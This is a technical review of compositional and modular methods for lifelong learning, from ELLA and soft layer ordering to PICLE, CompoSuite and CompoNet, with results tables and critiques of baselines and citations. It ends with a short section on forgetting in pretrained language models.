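If the first task is to compute $2x+1$, a single module solves it just as well as a "double" module followed by an "add one" module, and no amount of data from this task favours the second solution. The smaller modules have an advantage only when the learner meets $2(x+1)$, which can be computed with the same two modules in the opposite order.

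### Double and add one

Suppose the learner has the two small modules and is given a third task with two examples, in which 0 gives 2 and 1 gives 6. The modules can form eight different chains of three steps.

| Chain, in the order applied | Function | Result for 0 | Result for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double, double, double | $8x$ | 0 | 8 |
| Double, double, add one | $4x+1$ | 1 | 5 |
| Double, add one, double | $4x+2$ | 2 | 6 |
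| Double, add one, add one | $2x+2$ | 2 | 4 |
| Add one, double, double | $4x+4$ | 4 | 8 |
| Add one, double, add one | $2x+3$ | 3 | 5 |
| Add one, add one, double | $2x+4$ | 4 | 6 |
| Add one, add one, add one | $x+3$ | 3 | 4 |

Only "double, add one, double" fits both examples. The learner has not changed either module, so it still does the first two tasks perfectly. Two examples were enough because the learner considered only eight functions. If the real task is a different function that also fits both examples, the learner's answers for other inputs will be wrong.

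This search cannot solve a fourth task, $3x+1$. "Double" multiplies the slope by two and "add one" does not change it, so the slope of any chain is a power of two. Turning "double" into "triple" would let the learner solve the new task with "triple, add one", but its answer to the first task would become $3x+1$ instead of $2x+1$, and its answer to the third would become $9x+3$ instead of $4x+2$. Replay would not fix this. If the learner trains the multiplier on an old example (1 gives 3) together with a new one (1 gives 4), the multiplier settles at 2.5, which is wrong for both tasks. The learner needs a third module, so its next search over three-step chains will cover 27 candidates.

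Sometimes the learner should change an existing module. If it learned "double" from a few noisy examples, the multiplier might be 1.9 instead of 2. Cleaner data from a later task would pull the multiplier towards 2, which would also improve performance on the first task. So when a new task fits badly, the learner has to work out whether one of its modules is inaccurate or missing.

### ELLA's shared dictionary

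An early method for linear models came from Ruvolo and Eaton (2013), in *ELLA*. The learner keeps a dictionary $L$, a matrix whose $k$ columns are themselves linear models, and builds the weights for task $t$ as a combination of them:

$$\theta^{(t)} = L\,s^{(t)}$$

The vector $s^{(t)}$ records how much of each column the task uses. A penalty keeps most of its entries at zero, so that each column becomes a piece of knowledge that is useful by itself. When a new task arrives, the learner takes three steps.

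1. It trains a model $\theta^{(t)}$ on the new task's data alone. It also computes a matrix $D^{(t)}$ that measures how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from $\theta^{(t)}$.
2. It holds the dictionary fixed and chooses the $s$ that minimises $\mu\lVert s\rVert_1 + (\theta^{(t)} - Ls)^\top D^{(t)} (\theta^{(t)} - Ls)$, where $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty on non-zero entries.
3. It holds the $s$ vectors of all tasks fixed and solves for the dictionary that minimises the average of these errors over every task so far, plus a penalty on large entries.

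Step 3 needs only running sums, so the learner can improve the dictionary without going back over old data. The learner revises an old task's $s$ only when that task returns, but the task can still benefit when the dictionary columns it uses improve.

Ruvolo and Eaton compared ELLA with a batch method that trains on all tasks together. The table gives performance as a percentage of the batch method's.

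| Tasks | Independent training | ELLA |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting land mines in 29 regions | 98.0 | 99.7 |
| Recognising facial movements, 21 tasks | 97.3 | 99.4 |
| Predicting exam scores in 139 schools | 97.2 | 98.9 |
| 100 artificial tasks built from six shared components | 92.9 | 97.7 |

ELLA finished at least 1,350 times faster than the batch method. Its gains on the real data were small because independent training was already within 3% of the batch method, and for facial movements the gain was smaller than the spread between runs. On the artificial tasks, independent training was further behind, and ELLA closed about two-thirds of the gap. Performance on earlier tasks also improved as later ones arrived, especially on those ELLA had learned first, when the dictionary was still poor.

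Ruvolo and Eaton proved that changes to the dictionary shrink in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ tasks, assuming that tasks come independently from one fixed distribution. Each new task has a weight of $1/T$ in the average over tasks, or 1% by the hundredth task, which would make the learner slow to adjust if the kind of task changed.

### Separate stages for structure and modules

ELLA adds models together but cannot feed one model's output into another. Mendez and Eaton (2020), in *Lifelong Learning of Compositional Structures*, applied a similar alternation to neural networks, using layers as the modules. Their full algorithm is as follows.

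1. **Initialise.** The learner trains its modules on the first four tasks together. Each task has a fixed, random arrangement of modules, which encourages modules that work in several positions.
2. **Learn the structure.** For each later task, it freezes the modules and trains only the structure. In most experiments this took 99 of the 100 passes over the task's data.
3. **Try one new module.** During step 2 it also trains one extra module, including it in one training step and leaving it out of the next. By the end, the learner has a working solution with the new module and another without it.
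4. **Adapt the modules.** It freezes the structure and updates the modules for one pass, using plain training, elastic weight consolidation or replay. It continues to switch the new module in and out.
5. **Keep or discard.** It keeps the new module only if accuracy on held-out validation data is at least 5% higher with it, in relative terms. If accuracy is 0.80 without the module, it must reach 0.84 with it.
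6. **Store.** It saves what later updates will need, such as 32 examples of the task for replay.

The learner freezes its modules first because their arrangement is usually wrong at the start of a task, so errors are a poor guide to how the modules should change. If the arithmetic learner began learning $4x+2$ with three uses of "add one" and adjusted that module to reduce the error, it would damage a module that was already correct.

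Gradient descent cannot choose between separate chains, so the structure has to be something it can change gradually. The main version uses soft layer ordering, which Meyerson and Miikkulainen introduced. Every module runs at every depth of the network, and the structure sets how much each one counts:

$$h_0 = \mathcal{E}^{(t)}(x), \qquad h_j = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \psi^{(t)}_{i,j}\, m_i(h_{j-1}), \qquad f^{(t)}(x) = \mathcal{D}^{(t)}(h_k)$$

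Here $m_i$ is module $i$, $\psi^{(t)}_{i,j}$ is its share of the output at depth $j$ for task $t$, and the shares at each depth add up to one. $\mathcal{E}^{(t)}$ and $\mathcal{D}^{(t)}$ are the task's own input and output layers. The network's depth equals the initial number of modules, $k$, which was four. In the digit experiments, learning a new structure therefore meant training 16 shares and an output layer while about 16,000 module weights stayed frozen.

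Mixing makes old modules more flexible. For example, a learner with only the modules "double" and "add one" can compute $3x+1$ in two soft steps. At the first depth it gives each module a weight of one half, which turns $x$ into $1.5x + 0.5$. At the second it uses only "double", which gives exactly $3x+1$, but a programmer would not recognise "half double, half add one" as a step. These two modules cannot produce $x^2$, because mixing and chaining straight-line functions gives only straight-line functions.

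### Nine versions on eight data sets

Mendez and Eaton combined three kinds of structure with the three ways of updating modules to make nine versions. The structures were weighted sums of linear models, soft layer ordering, and soft gating, in which a separate network computes each module's share from the input. They tested the linear versions on ELLA's three real data sets and the deep ones on five image sets: pairs of digits, pairs of clothing items, bird species, CIFAR-100 and handwritten alphabets. They chose data with no obvious compositional structure to see whether the method depends on such structure.

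One baseline used the same modules but trained them together with the structure. The other was an ordinary network shared by all tasks, except for each task's own input and output layers. The table gives final accuracy in per cent with soft layer ordering.

| Learner | Digits, plain training | Digits, replay | CIFAR-100, plain training | CIFAR-100, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stages, may add modules | 97.3 | 97.6 | 73.0 | 77.6 |
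| Separate stages, four modules | 96.5 | 96.5 | 54.8 | 58.7 |
| Modules and structure trained together | 67.4 | 94.2 | 43.9 | 65.8 |
| Ordinary shared network | 64.4 | 91.2 | 36.6 | 51.6 |

Separating the stages helped most when nothing else protected the modules. On digits, it raised accuracy by 29 points with plain training and by about two points with replay. Part of the reason may be that the separated learner changed its modules in only one pass out of a hundred, which gave it little chance to forget. In tests of different schedules, less frequent updates generally gave better results.

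With only four modules, the separated learner forgot very little, but its accuracy just after each task was generally lower than that of the learner that trained everything together. Adding modules closed much of this gap and was essential on CIFAR-100, where the learner ended with about 19 modules for 20 tasks and most of the added ones mattered to only one task. Three modules at four depths allow 81 arrangements, which would have been more than enough if the tasks had been different arrangements of the same parts. On the 50 alphabets, the learner needed only about nine modules, and several of the added ones served more than one task.

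Updating old modules turned out to matter less for accuracy. A version that froze them for good after the first four tasks and could only add new ones scored 99.1% on digits and 78.4% on CIFAR-100, better than every soft-ordering version that kept updating them. It used ten modules for the ten digit tasks, while the replay version used about five, so updating mainly saved memory. Updating did help on a more varied stream of 40 tasks that mixed digits, clothing and birds:

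| Learner, mixed stream | All tasks (%) | Bird tasks only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stages with replay, may add modules | 86.5 | 74.2 |
| Modules frozen after four tasks, may add modules | 83.8 | 68.7 |
| Modules and structure trained together, with replay | 72.8 | 47.6 |
| Ordinary shared network, with replay | 47.4 | 7.1 |

Each bird task had ten species, so the ordinary network did no better than guessing.

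With four modules, frozen after the first four tasks, soft gating reached 77.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 48.8% for soft ordering. This is weak evidence that modules can be reused with little extra storage, because in these image networks each task had its own gating network with the same architecture as the main network. The learner stored about as much for each task's structure as a separate network would need. Gating also failed on the bird tasks, which had only about 120 training images each.

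Mendez and Eaton also made a data set that really was compositional, with coloured shapes in different corners of an image. With replay, the learner that could add modules scored 91.8%, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary network. This gap is smaller than one might expect for compositional data, but variation in shape, colour and position may be easy for any network to learn. On exam scores, a single linear model for all schools beat the modular learner with two of the three update methods, presumably because the schools are so alike.

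The experiments omit the most important baseline for measuring reuse, a separate network for each task. "Forward" performance here is accuracy just after each task, relative to an ordinary network trained without protection against forgetting. The results show that the modular learner forgets less than a shared network and copes better with varied tasks, but not how much earlier tasks helped with later ones. On a similar CIFAR-100 stream, van de Ven and colleagues found that beating plain sequential training is much easier than beating separate networks.

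The researchers found some direct evidence that the modules became reusable functions. Removing any one of the original four reduced accuracy by more than 5% on several tasks in every image set. In another test, the learner drew the digit 4 in ten different tasks. Raising one module's share made the lines thinner in both tasks the researchers inspected, most strongly at the first depth.

### Freezing parts and searching for paths

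Many other modular learners freeze each module after its first task. This prevents them from forgetting what the module does, but they must learn it well from one task's data, and they need a good way to search for combinations of modules.

*PathNet* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2017) uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for a path through the network's modules for each task. In the digit experiments, the network had three layers of ten modules, and a path could use up to three modules per layer, which allows about 1.7 million paths with three modules in every layer. The learner starts with 64 random paths. It repeatedly picks two, trains each briefly, and replaces the worse one with a slightly altered copy of the better one. After many rounds, it freezes the best path and resets all the other weights to random values before the next task.

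On noisy pairs of digits, PathNet learned the second task in 167 rounds on average, compared with 195 for a network trained from scratch and 229 for one that continued training from the first task. On Atari games, its average speed-up was 1.33, compared with 1.16 for continued training. Each experiment had only two tasks, however, so the library of modules stayed small. The speed-up was not correlated with the number of old modules in the new path. Fernando and colleagues take this to mean that the search found when to share modules and when not to, but it is still unclear how much of the gain came from reuse. Without the reset, PathNet did no better than continued training.

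*HOUDINI* (Valkov, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2018) searches for a program that combines functions from a library. Each function has a type that specifies what it accepts and returns, such as an image or a list of numbers. Operations such as "apply this to every item in the list" join the functions together. For example, a program could count the 5s in a list of pictures by applying a digit recogniser to each picture and adding up the results. The search skips programs whose types do not match and tries shorter programs first, training each candidate before evaluating it.

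HOUDINI can reuse the later parts of a solution as well as the early ones. For example, it can reuse a counter learned on one kind of picture for another kind, so it only needs to train a new recogniser. On a grid of speed-limit signs, it found a shortest-path program with the same structure as the Bellman-Ford algorithm. Functions from finished tasks stay frozen, but HOUDINI can choose an untrained copy instead, which protects it from negative transfer. However, the library grows with every task, which increases the number of programs to train.

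### Testing what transfers

*Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors* (Veniat, Denoyer and Ranzato, 2020) restricted the search much more tightly. Its method, MNTDP, runs the new task's data through the path used for each past task and picks the path whose features work best with a nearest-neighbour classifier. It then considers only variations that keep some of that path's early modules and add new ones after them. Ten modules at each of seven layers would allow ten million paths, but MNTDP would train only seven.

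They also built a set of streams called CTrL to test particular kinds of transfer. In four of them, the last task is related to the first, with unrelated tasks in between. The scores below are the gain in accuracy on the last task over a network trained on that task alone.

| Last task | MNTDP | Elastic weight consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first, with much less data | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Same as the first, with much more data | 0.0 | -0.3 |
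| Same as the first, with a different background colour | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Same as the first, with shuffled labels | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Unrelated to any earlier task | 0.0 | -0.4 |

MNTDP could add capacity, so it avoided the losses that the weight penalty caused on the second and fifth streams. It gained nothing when only the background colour changed. In that case the learner should replace the first module and keep the later ones, but MNTDP cannot find this kind of reuse because its search excludes such paths to save computation.

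The same experiments show why the usual benchmarks reveal little about reuse. On ten-task versions of scrambled digits and CIFAR-100, MNTDP shared no modules, because every task was distinct and had plenty of data. On a CTrL stream of 100 tasks, many with little data, it beat separate networks by 18 points with less than half their memory. When Veniat and colleagues replaced the nearest past path with a random one, the learner stopped sharing modules, so sharing depended on choosing the path well.

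### Selecting modules without a task label

MNTDP and most other modular learners look up each old task's path by the task's number. Without the number, they have to work out which modules an input needs, and they can forget how to do this.

Ostapenko, Rodríguez and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning via Local Module Composition*, measured the damage on the five short CTrL streams. One comparison used soft gating with frozen modules, adapted from Mendez and Eaton's method, first with a separate gating network for each task and then with one gating network for all. These are accuracies averaged over the five streams:

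| Method | Task number given at test time | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | Yes | 63.2 |
| Soft gating, one gating network per task | Yes | 63.3 |
| Soft gating, one shared gating network | No | 24.8 |
| MNTDP | Yes | 65.3 |
| MNTDP, choosing the path with the most confident output | No | 38.2 |
| Local module composition | No | 63.3 |

With the shared gating network, accuracy on old tasks fell by 34 to 42 points, even though no module had changed, because the network had forgotten how to select the modules. Besides local module composition, the method that Ostapenko and colleagues proposed, only the two methods that had a task number and their own stored paths or gates avoided this.

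In that method, each module has a small companion network that tries to reconstruct the module's input from its output. The reconstruction error is low for inputs like those the module trained on, so modules with lower errors get more weight at each layer. Each companion network is frozen along with its module, so training a new module doesn't change the old errors. If every module in a layer has a high error on an input, the learner adds a new module there. In a first stage called projection, it trains the new module to produce outputs that give low reconstruction errors in the modules after it. This addresses the problem of a counter that was trained on bright spots but receives dark ones, because the new detector has to learn the format that the counter was trained on.

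Ostapenko and colleagues tested new combinations using coloured handwritten digits. Five pairs of digits and five combinations of foreground and background colour gave 25 possible tasks, and they trained on only five, with each digit pair in one colour scheme. Local module composition did much better on the 20 unseen tasks than elastic weight consolidation or MNTDP. On 0 and 1 with their colours swapped, for example, MNTDP was 24 points behind. MNTDP had to reuse the path it had trained on 0 and 1 in the other colours, whereas local module composition could use its local scores to pick a different first module for each image. Without the projection stage, performance on the unseen tasks collapsed.

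Local scores become less reliable as the library grows. On the stream of 100 tasks, the method reached 63.9% accuracy with 32 modules, while MNTDP, which was given the task numbers, reached 68.9% with 142. With settings that produced 98 modules, the method's accuracy dropped to about 61%.

### Searching a large library

In *A Probabilistic Framework for Modular Continual Learning*, Valkov, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce the computation needed for a wide search. Their method, PICLE, estimates how good a path will be before training it, using a different approach for each end of the network.

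To reuse early modules, the learner stores a simple statistical summary of the inputs each module received in training. It builds a path from the first layer up. At each step, it adds the old module whose training inputs best match the inputs that module would receive on the new task, with some preference for modules that performed well on their original task. It trains one network for each path length. Unlike MNTDP, it can combine modules from different past solutions.

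Later modules are harder to judge because the early modules that will supply their inputs have not been trained yet. PICLE assumes that two groups of modules that compute similar functions will probably perform about equally well on the new task. After training a few candidates, it predicts the scores of the rest and trains only the most promising. It also trains a fresh network for every task, in case nothing in the library helps. The number of networks it trains per task stays constant as the library grows.

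Each test task combined a kind of image with a pattern, such as whether two pictures both show a number below 5. With eight layers, the sixth task has up to $6^8$, or about 1.7 million, possible paths. The table shows the gain on the last task over a fresh network, in percentage points.

| Last task | Random search | HOUDINI | MNTDP | PICLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few examples, with the images of one old task and the pattern of another | 5.9 | 4.5 | 11.4 | 46.1 |
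| An old pattern on a new kind of image | 1.8 | 11.0 | 9.7 | 22.3 |
| An old pattern on a different form of input | 25.7 | 30.3 | 0.0 | 23.7 |

The first row is the case that composition is meant to solve. MNTDP fell far behind there because it found the right modules for the images but could not connect them to the pattern module from another solution. HOUDINI, which searches exhaustively, did best in the last row, where the new form of input left only 216 paths to consider. PICLE's estimates therefore help when there are too many paths to search exhaustively, but do slightly worse than exhaustive search when there are few.

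PICLE averaged 69.7% on the CTrL stream of 100 tasks, compared with 65.6% for MNTDP, 64.5% for local module composition and 55.0% for separate networks. The lead of nearly 15 points over separate networks is good evidence of reuse. But Valkov and colleagues gave every learner the task's identity, and they built their own tests from recurring parts.

PICLE did not improve any earlier task because, like HOUDINI and MNTDP, it freezes every old module. When the first task came back with much more data, its old solution stayed the same. In the corresponding CTrL stream, Ostapenko and colleagues found that local module composition gained 2.3 points on old tasks, because without a task number it could send the first task's images to modules trained on the larger data set. An ordinary network with replay, a single output layer and no task number gained 6.0 points on old tasks and had the highest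 final accuracy on that stream, 65.3%, ahead of every modular method.

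## Composition in lifelong reinforcement learning

The modular learners for digits and photographs received a data set with each new task. In reinforcement learning, an agent must collect its own data by following its policy, the function that chooses an action in each state. Tasks can differ in their rewards, as when a robot must put a plate on a shelf instead of in a bin. They can also differ in their dynamics, as when the robot gets a different arm and the same command moves it differently.

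Transfer helps more in reinforcement learning because a poor policy collects poor data. Suppose a task gives a reward only after four correct choices in a row, each from four options. An agent that acts at random succeeds about once in 256 attempts. If an old policy gets the first three choices right, the agent only has to guess the last one. It then succeeds about once in four attempts and soon has rewards to learn from, even though the old policy does not solve the task. Similarly, exploring with old policies sped up learning on the robot-arm tasks of Wołczyk and colleagues. Mendez and Eaton describe another method, by Garcia and Thomas, that gives each task its own model and shares only knowledge about how to explore.

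Mendez and Eaton found far fewer lifelong methods for reinforcement learning than for supervised learning. Only one of the reinforcement learning methods trained on explicitly compositional tasks in sequence, and they had developed it with a colleague.

### Chaining skills and chaining functions

Composition in reinforcement learning has usually meant temporal composition, which chains skills in time. In the *options* framework, introduced by Sutton and colleagues in 1999, each skill is a complete policy that runs until it finishes, and a higher-level policy then picks the next. Functional composition divides the policy into parts. Mendez and Eaton illustrate the difference with an IIWA industrial arm that picks up a can and puts it down elsewhere.

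| | Temporal composition | Functional composition |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Grasp, lift, place | Find where to grasp, plan a path, drive the joints |
| Active at any moment | One part | All parts |
| Example of reuse | Putting the can on a shelf with the same arm | Moving the can with a different arm |

They also describe a family of tasks that combine a robot, an objective, an obstacle and an object. One module can find the object's grasping points, and another can find the space that the obstacle leaves free. A third plans a path to the objective, and a fourth turns the plan into joint movements for the particular robot. With four options for each choice, 16 modules could cover 256 tasks. A grasping skill, by contrast, has to suit the arm, the object and any obstacle. If each combination needs its own skill, the agent may need up to 64 skills just for grasping, though it could use each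 one for all four objectives.

Most research on skills has studied agents that learn a single task. Such an agent must discover skills while solving the task, which often takes more effort than the skills save. A lifelong learner can spread that effort over many tasks. Mendez and Eaton suggest building each skill from functional modules, so that an agent with a new arm would replace only the joint module in each skill. They knew of no earlier work that had tried this.

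### Policies built from shared factors

PG-ELLA is a reinforcement learning version of ELLA, the method that builds each task's weights from a shared dictionary. It trains a policy for each task from scratch and only then relates it to earlier ones, so earlier tasks don't help the agent explore. *Lifelong Policy Gradient Learning of Factored Policies for Faster Training Without Forgetting* (Mendez, Wang and Eaton, 2020) reverses the order. The weights for task $t$ are again $\theta^{(t)} = L\,s^{(t)}$, where each of the $k$ columns of $L$ is a full set of policy weights.

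1. **Fill the dictionary.** On each of the first $k$ tasks, the agent trains a combination of the existing columns plus a vector of corrections. The corrections become the next column, so each column adds something that the earlier ones lacked.
2. **Learn the task.** On later tasks, the agent freezes $L$ and adjusts only $s^{(t)}$, in the direction that raises its expected reward. With five columns it searches over five numbers, and from its first step it acts with a combination of old policies.
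3. **Update the dictionary.** It then approximates the reward on the task near the weights it found, using the slope and curvature there, and solves for the $L$ with the best average over all tasks so far.

ELLA's update leaves out the slope because it assumes that each task's model is already optimal, where the slope is zero. A policy restricted to combinations of $L$'s columns usually isn't optimal, so the new method has to include the slope.

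Mendez and colleagues tested the method on simulated running, hopping and walking robots. Each task changed either gravity or the size and mass of four body parts, by up to half in either direction. The method learned faster than separate policies in all six experiments and ended with better policies in five. Elastic weight consolidation learned even faster in four experiments because its single shared policy was a good starting point. However, it failed to match separate policies in two and forgot earlier tasks in five, while the factored policies showed no forgetting.

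The harder test used Meta-World, the collection of robot-arm tasks from which Wołczyk and colleagues chose their ten tasks. On streams of 10 and 48 tasks, the factored method was the only one that learned faster than separate policies. It forgot a little on the 10-task stream and nothing on the 48-task stream.

More parameters do not explain these results. Enlarging the elastic weight consolidation network until it had about as many weights as the factored method made little difference. The network sizes imply that 48 separate policies need about 68,000 weights in total, while the factored method needs about 10,000, including an output layer for each task.

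The learner needs much more memory than this during training, however, because the update in step 3 uses a matrix with an entry for every pair of dictionary weights. With three columns of about 1,280 weights each, the matrix has roughly 15 million entries. It does not grow with the number of tasks, but for policies this small, storing it takes far more memory than storing every policy separately.

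Like ELLA, the method adds up whole models, which Mendez and Eaton call a rudimentary form of composition.

### Where the 82.5% comes from

The survey cites an 82.5% improvement over non-compositional methods in the factored-policy work as early evidence for composition. That figure is not in the text of the 2020 paper, but it matches Mendez and Eaton's supervised experiments on the mixed stream of 40 image tasks, where the modular learner's accuracy of 86.5% was 1.825 times the ordinary shared network's 47.4%. The survey therefore probably cites the wrong paper for a result that does not involve reinforcement learning.

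The improvement also depends on a weak baseline, an ordinary network that failed on the bird tasks. The improvement is 19% over a network that had the same kind of modules but trained them together with their arrangement, and 3% over modules that the learner froze after the first four tasks.

### Search, explore, then update

Mendez, van Seijen and Eaton (2022), in *Modular Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neural Composition*, build policies from functional modules. They assume that every task is a path through a shared set of subproblems, use one module for each subproblem, and arrange the modules in layers to limit the number of paths. The agent goes through three stages for each new task.

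1. **Search.** It tries different combinations of its existing modules in the environment and looks for the one that earns the most reward.
2. **Explore.** It trains on the task with that combination by ordinary reinforcement learning, which also gives it much better data than random actions would.
3. **Update.** It improves the shared modules with what it learned, while replaying stored experience from earlier tasks.

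Mendez and Eaton's supervised algorithm also chooses how to arrange the modules before it changes them. Reinforcement learning needs an additional stage because an agent has no data set until it acts.

Replay is difficult in the third stage because the stored experience comes from an older policy. If the updated modules favour an action that the old policy never tried, the agent cannot tell from the stored data whether the action is bad, and it is not allowed to go back and check. Mendez, van Seijen and Eaton therefore used batch reinforcement learning, a set of methods that learn from fixed data and keep the new policy close to the actions in that data.

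The experiments cover two domains. The first is a grid world with 64 tasks, in which the agent must reach a target of one of four colours. The tasks also vary in the objects along the way (walls, floor markings, food or lava) and in what the action commands do. For example, "turn left" may move the agent forward. An agent that can reach the red target under one set of commands and the green target under another should be able to reach the red target under the second set by recombining what it knows. The second domain has 48 simulated robot tasks, which combine four arms, four objects and three kinds of obstacle.

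Mendez and colleagues report that separating the stages made training faster and avoided forgetting, although the agent never returned to an earlier task. Replay with batch reinforcement learning also outperformed existing lifelong methods. According to the survey, the method handled sequences of tens of tasks, far longer than earlier replay methods had handled.

These domains suit the method because the researchers built the tasks from the same kind of parts that the modules represent. The results show that an agent can reuse such parts when they exist, but they are much weaker evidence about tasks whose parts nobody has designed.

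The search also takes more data than in supervised learning, because the agent must gather experience in the environment to test each path, whereas a supervised learner can test every path on data it already has.

### 256 tasks from sixteen elements

Mendez, Hussing and colleagues (2022), in *CompoSuite*, turned the survey's robot example into a benchmark. A task takes one element from each column:

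| Robot arm | Object | Obstacle | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIWA | Box | None | Pick up and place in a bin |
| Jaco | Hollow box | Wall before the object | Push to a target |
| Panda | Plate | Doorway before the object | Drop in a trash can |
| Gen3 | Dumbbell | Wall before the goal | Place on a shelf |

The designers made the elements different enough that a policy for one task rarely works on another. For example, the dumbbell's weights are wider than the gripper, so the robot must grasp it by the bar. It can pick up the box from above. The wall and the doorway block opposite regions of the same space. The agent observes the positions of the object and obstacle but not their shapes, so it can also receive a code that identifies the four elements.

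The code makes it possible to test for composition without training on the new task. If an agent has learned to place a dumbbell in a bin with the IIWA and a plate on a shelf with the Jaco, it could put the plate on the shelf with the IIWA by replacing the module that drives the Jaco's joints with the one that drives the IIWA's.

The benchmark also shows why an agent needs overlapping tasks. Four tasks are enough to include all 16 elements, but if the IIWA arm has handled only the box, with no obstacle, the agent cannot tell which part of its behaviour belongs to the arm and which to the box. Schug and colleagues' proof that a learner can recover modules does not cover cases like this.

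Mendez and colleagues tested single-task agents, multi-task agents that use one network, and modular agents, both on the training tasks and on unseen combinations. They conclude that existing methods "fall short of fully exploiting" the structure of the tasks, so even modular agents do not reliably get the full benefit of compositional tasks.

Poor performance on a new combination could also come from poor exploration during training. Training on recorded data removes that difficulty. *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) provides recordings for CompoSuite, split into 224 training tasks and 32 unseen ones. Each element appears in 56 training tasks on average, so the unseen tasks test whether an agent can recombine elements it has seen many times. *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025) describes a million recorded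 steps per task in each of four versions, about a billion in total.

CompoSuite's tasks have known parts, but the benchmark is not usually used to test lifelong learning. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026) points out that CompoSuite and similar robot benchmarks train agents under static conditions. In the robot streams of Wołczyk and colleagues, tasks arrive in sequence but have no known parts.

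### Policies that call earlier policies

Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano (2024), in *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning*, avoid searching for modules. Their method, CompoNet, adds one policy per task, freezes it afterwards, and lets every later policy see its output. The output of policy $k$ in state $x$ is

$$\pi_k(x) = \sum_{j<k} a_j(x)\,\pi_j(x) + g_k\big(x, c_k(x)\big)$$

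The sum is a weighted average of the earlier policies' outputs, with weights $a_j(x)$ that depend on the state. The new network $g_k$ receives $c_k(x)$, a summary of those outputs, as extra input and adds a correction. If an old policy already solves the task, the agent can give it all the weight and learn a correction of zero. If none of the old policies helps, the correction can override the average.

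In one test on the game Space Invaders, the agent was given four random policies and one that had already learned the task. It concentrated on the useful policy and learned faster. In another test, it was given five random policies, ignored them, and learned about as well as an agent starting from scratch.

They then compared CompoNet with other methods on three streams of tasks. One had ten robot-arm tasks, repeated once, and the others had ten versions of Space Invaders and seven of Freeway, both Atari games. Success is the share of tasks solved at the end. Transfer measures learning speed relative to a network trained from scratch, as in the experiments of Wołczyk and colleagues.

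| Method | Robot: success | Robot: transfer | Space Invaders: success | Space Invaders: transfer | Freeway: success | Freeway: transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training, saving a copy after each task | 0.37 | -0.21 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Progressive networks | 0.41 | -0.04 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| PackNet | 0.24 | -0.67 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| CompoNet | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

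The row with saved copies best separates the effect of composition from that of size, because that method also stores a network for every task but never combines them. On Space Invaders it did as well as CompoNet, so the benefit there came from starting with old weights. On Freeway, CompoNet was ahead by 0.13 in success and 0.16 in transfer, probably because of composition. CompoNet also beat the 0.67 that Malagón and colleagues estimated for always starting from the best single earlier task.

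Extra parameters alone did not help. Progressive networks did worse than CompoNet in both games, even though they grow much faster. After 300 tasks, they have 44,850 sets of connections, while CompoNet has 300 modules.

The robot results are weak for every method. CompoNet had the only positive transfer score, but ten of the 20 tasks were exact repeats of earlier ones, and an agent that had learned good policies the first time could have reused them. CompoNet solved only 42% of the tasks by the end, so many of its old policies were probably not worth reusing.

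CompoNet has drawbacks for a lifelong learner. Task changes must be identified, performance on old tasks cannot improve because their policies are frozen, and each new policy needs the output of all the earlier ones. Malagón and colleagues calculate that the computation needed to run it grows in theory with the square of the number of tasks, though they measured no such growth with up to 300 tasks. Its smallest reusable part is a complete policy. If one policy is trained on the IIWA arm with a box and another on the Jaco arm with a plate, each combines knowledge of the arm with knowledge of the object, so a weighted average of their actions would not put the plate on a shelf with the IIWA. The correction network would have to learn most of that task.

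### Familiar skills in a new order

Recent work on robot models that follow written instructions has returned to temporal composition. With replay, the pretrained models hardly forgot the LIBERO tasks, but the experiment tested them on those same tasks, so it did not show whether they could combine tasks.

*Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (2026) uses a benchmark called RoboCombine to test whether models can combine skills they learned separately. The models train only on single skills. They then receive two familiar instructions joined by "then", and an attempt counts only if the robot completes both in the right order.

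Combining two skills is difficult because the second has to start from wherever the first left the arm and the objects, which may be unlike any starting position in its training data. Suppose a robot succeeds at each skill 90% of the time on its own. If the handover caused no extra failures and failures were independent, the robot would complete both skills in sequence about 81% of the time. A much lower success rate would mean that the handover was causing failures.

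In RoboCombine, each model makes 20 attempts at each of 19 pairs, or 380 in total. If the true success rate is 81%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points for a single pair and 2 for the total. The benchmark can therefore detect a moderate handover problem across all the pairs, but it can identify a particular pair as the cause only if the loss on that pair is large.

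## Reuse in pretrained language models and their agents

Most of the learners in earlier experiments started from random weights, so anything they reused had to come from the stream. A large language model starts with knowledge from an enormous amount of text, so it may forget less and need to discover fewer reusable parts.

In an essay published by Infinite Faculty on 29 May 2026, Andrew Lampinen argues that forgetting is no longer the main problem for pretrained language models. He points out that developers train them on general text, then on more selected text, then on example answers, and finally with rewards. These data differ so much that the procedure would fail if each stage wiped out what the model had learned before. Lampinen attributes this retention mainly to scale and pretraining, with help from routine measures such as penalties for drifting from the original model's predictions.

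Lampinen thinks the weak point is now cumulative learning, in which each thing learned makes the next one easier. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns another quickly, and may understand the old ones better as a result. A language model can often learn a new task from an explanation in its context, the text it is currently processing. But this learning disappears with the context unless something stores it, and Lampinen sees no general method for carrying it over to other tasks.

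The success of staged training is limited evidence that a deployed model can keep learning without forgetting. Developers choose the data for each stage, can mix in old data, and can test the result before release. A deployed model that learns from whatever arrives has none of these safeguards. Language models of every size tested lost general ability in the science-question experiments of *RL's Razor*, and pretrained robot models lost most of their old skills when they trained without replay.

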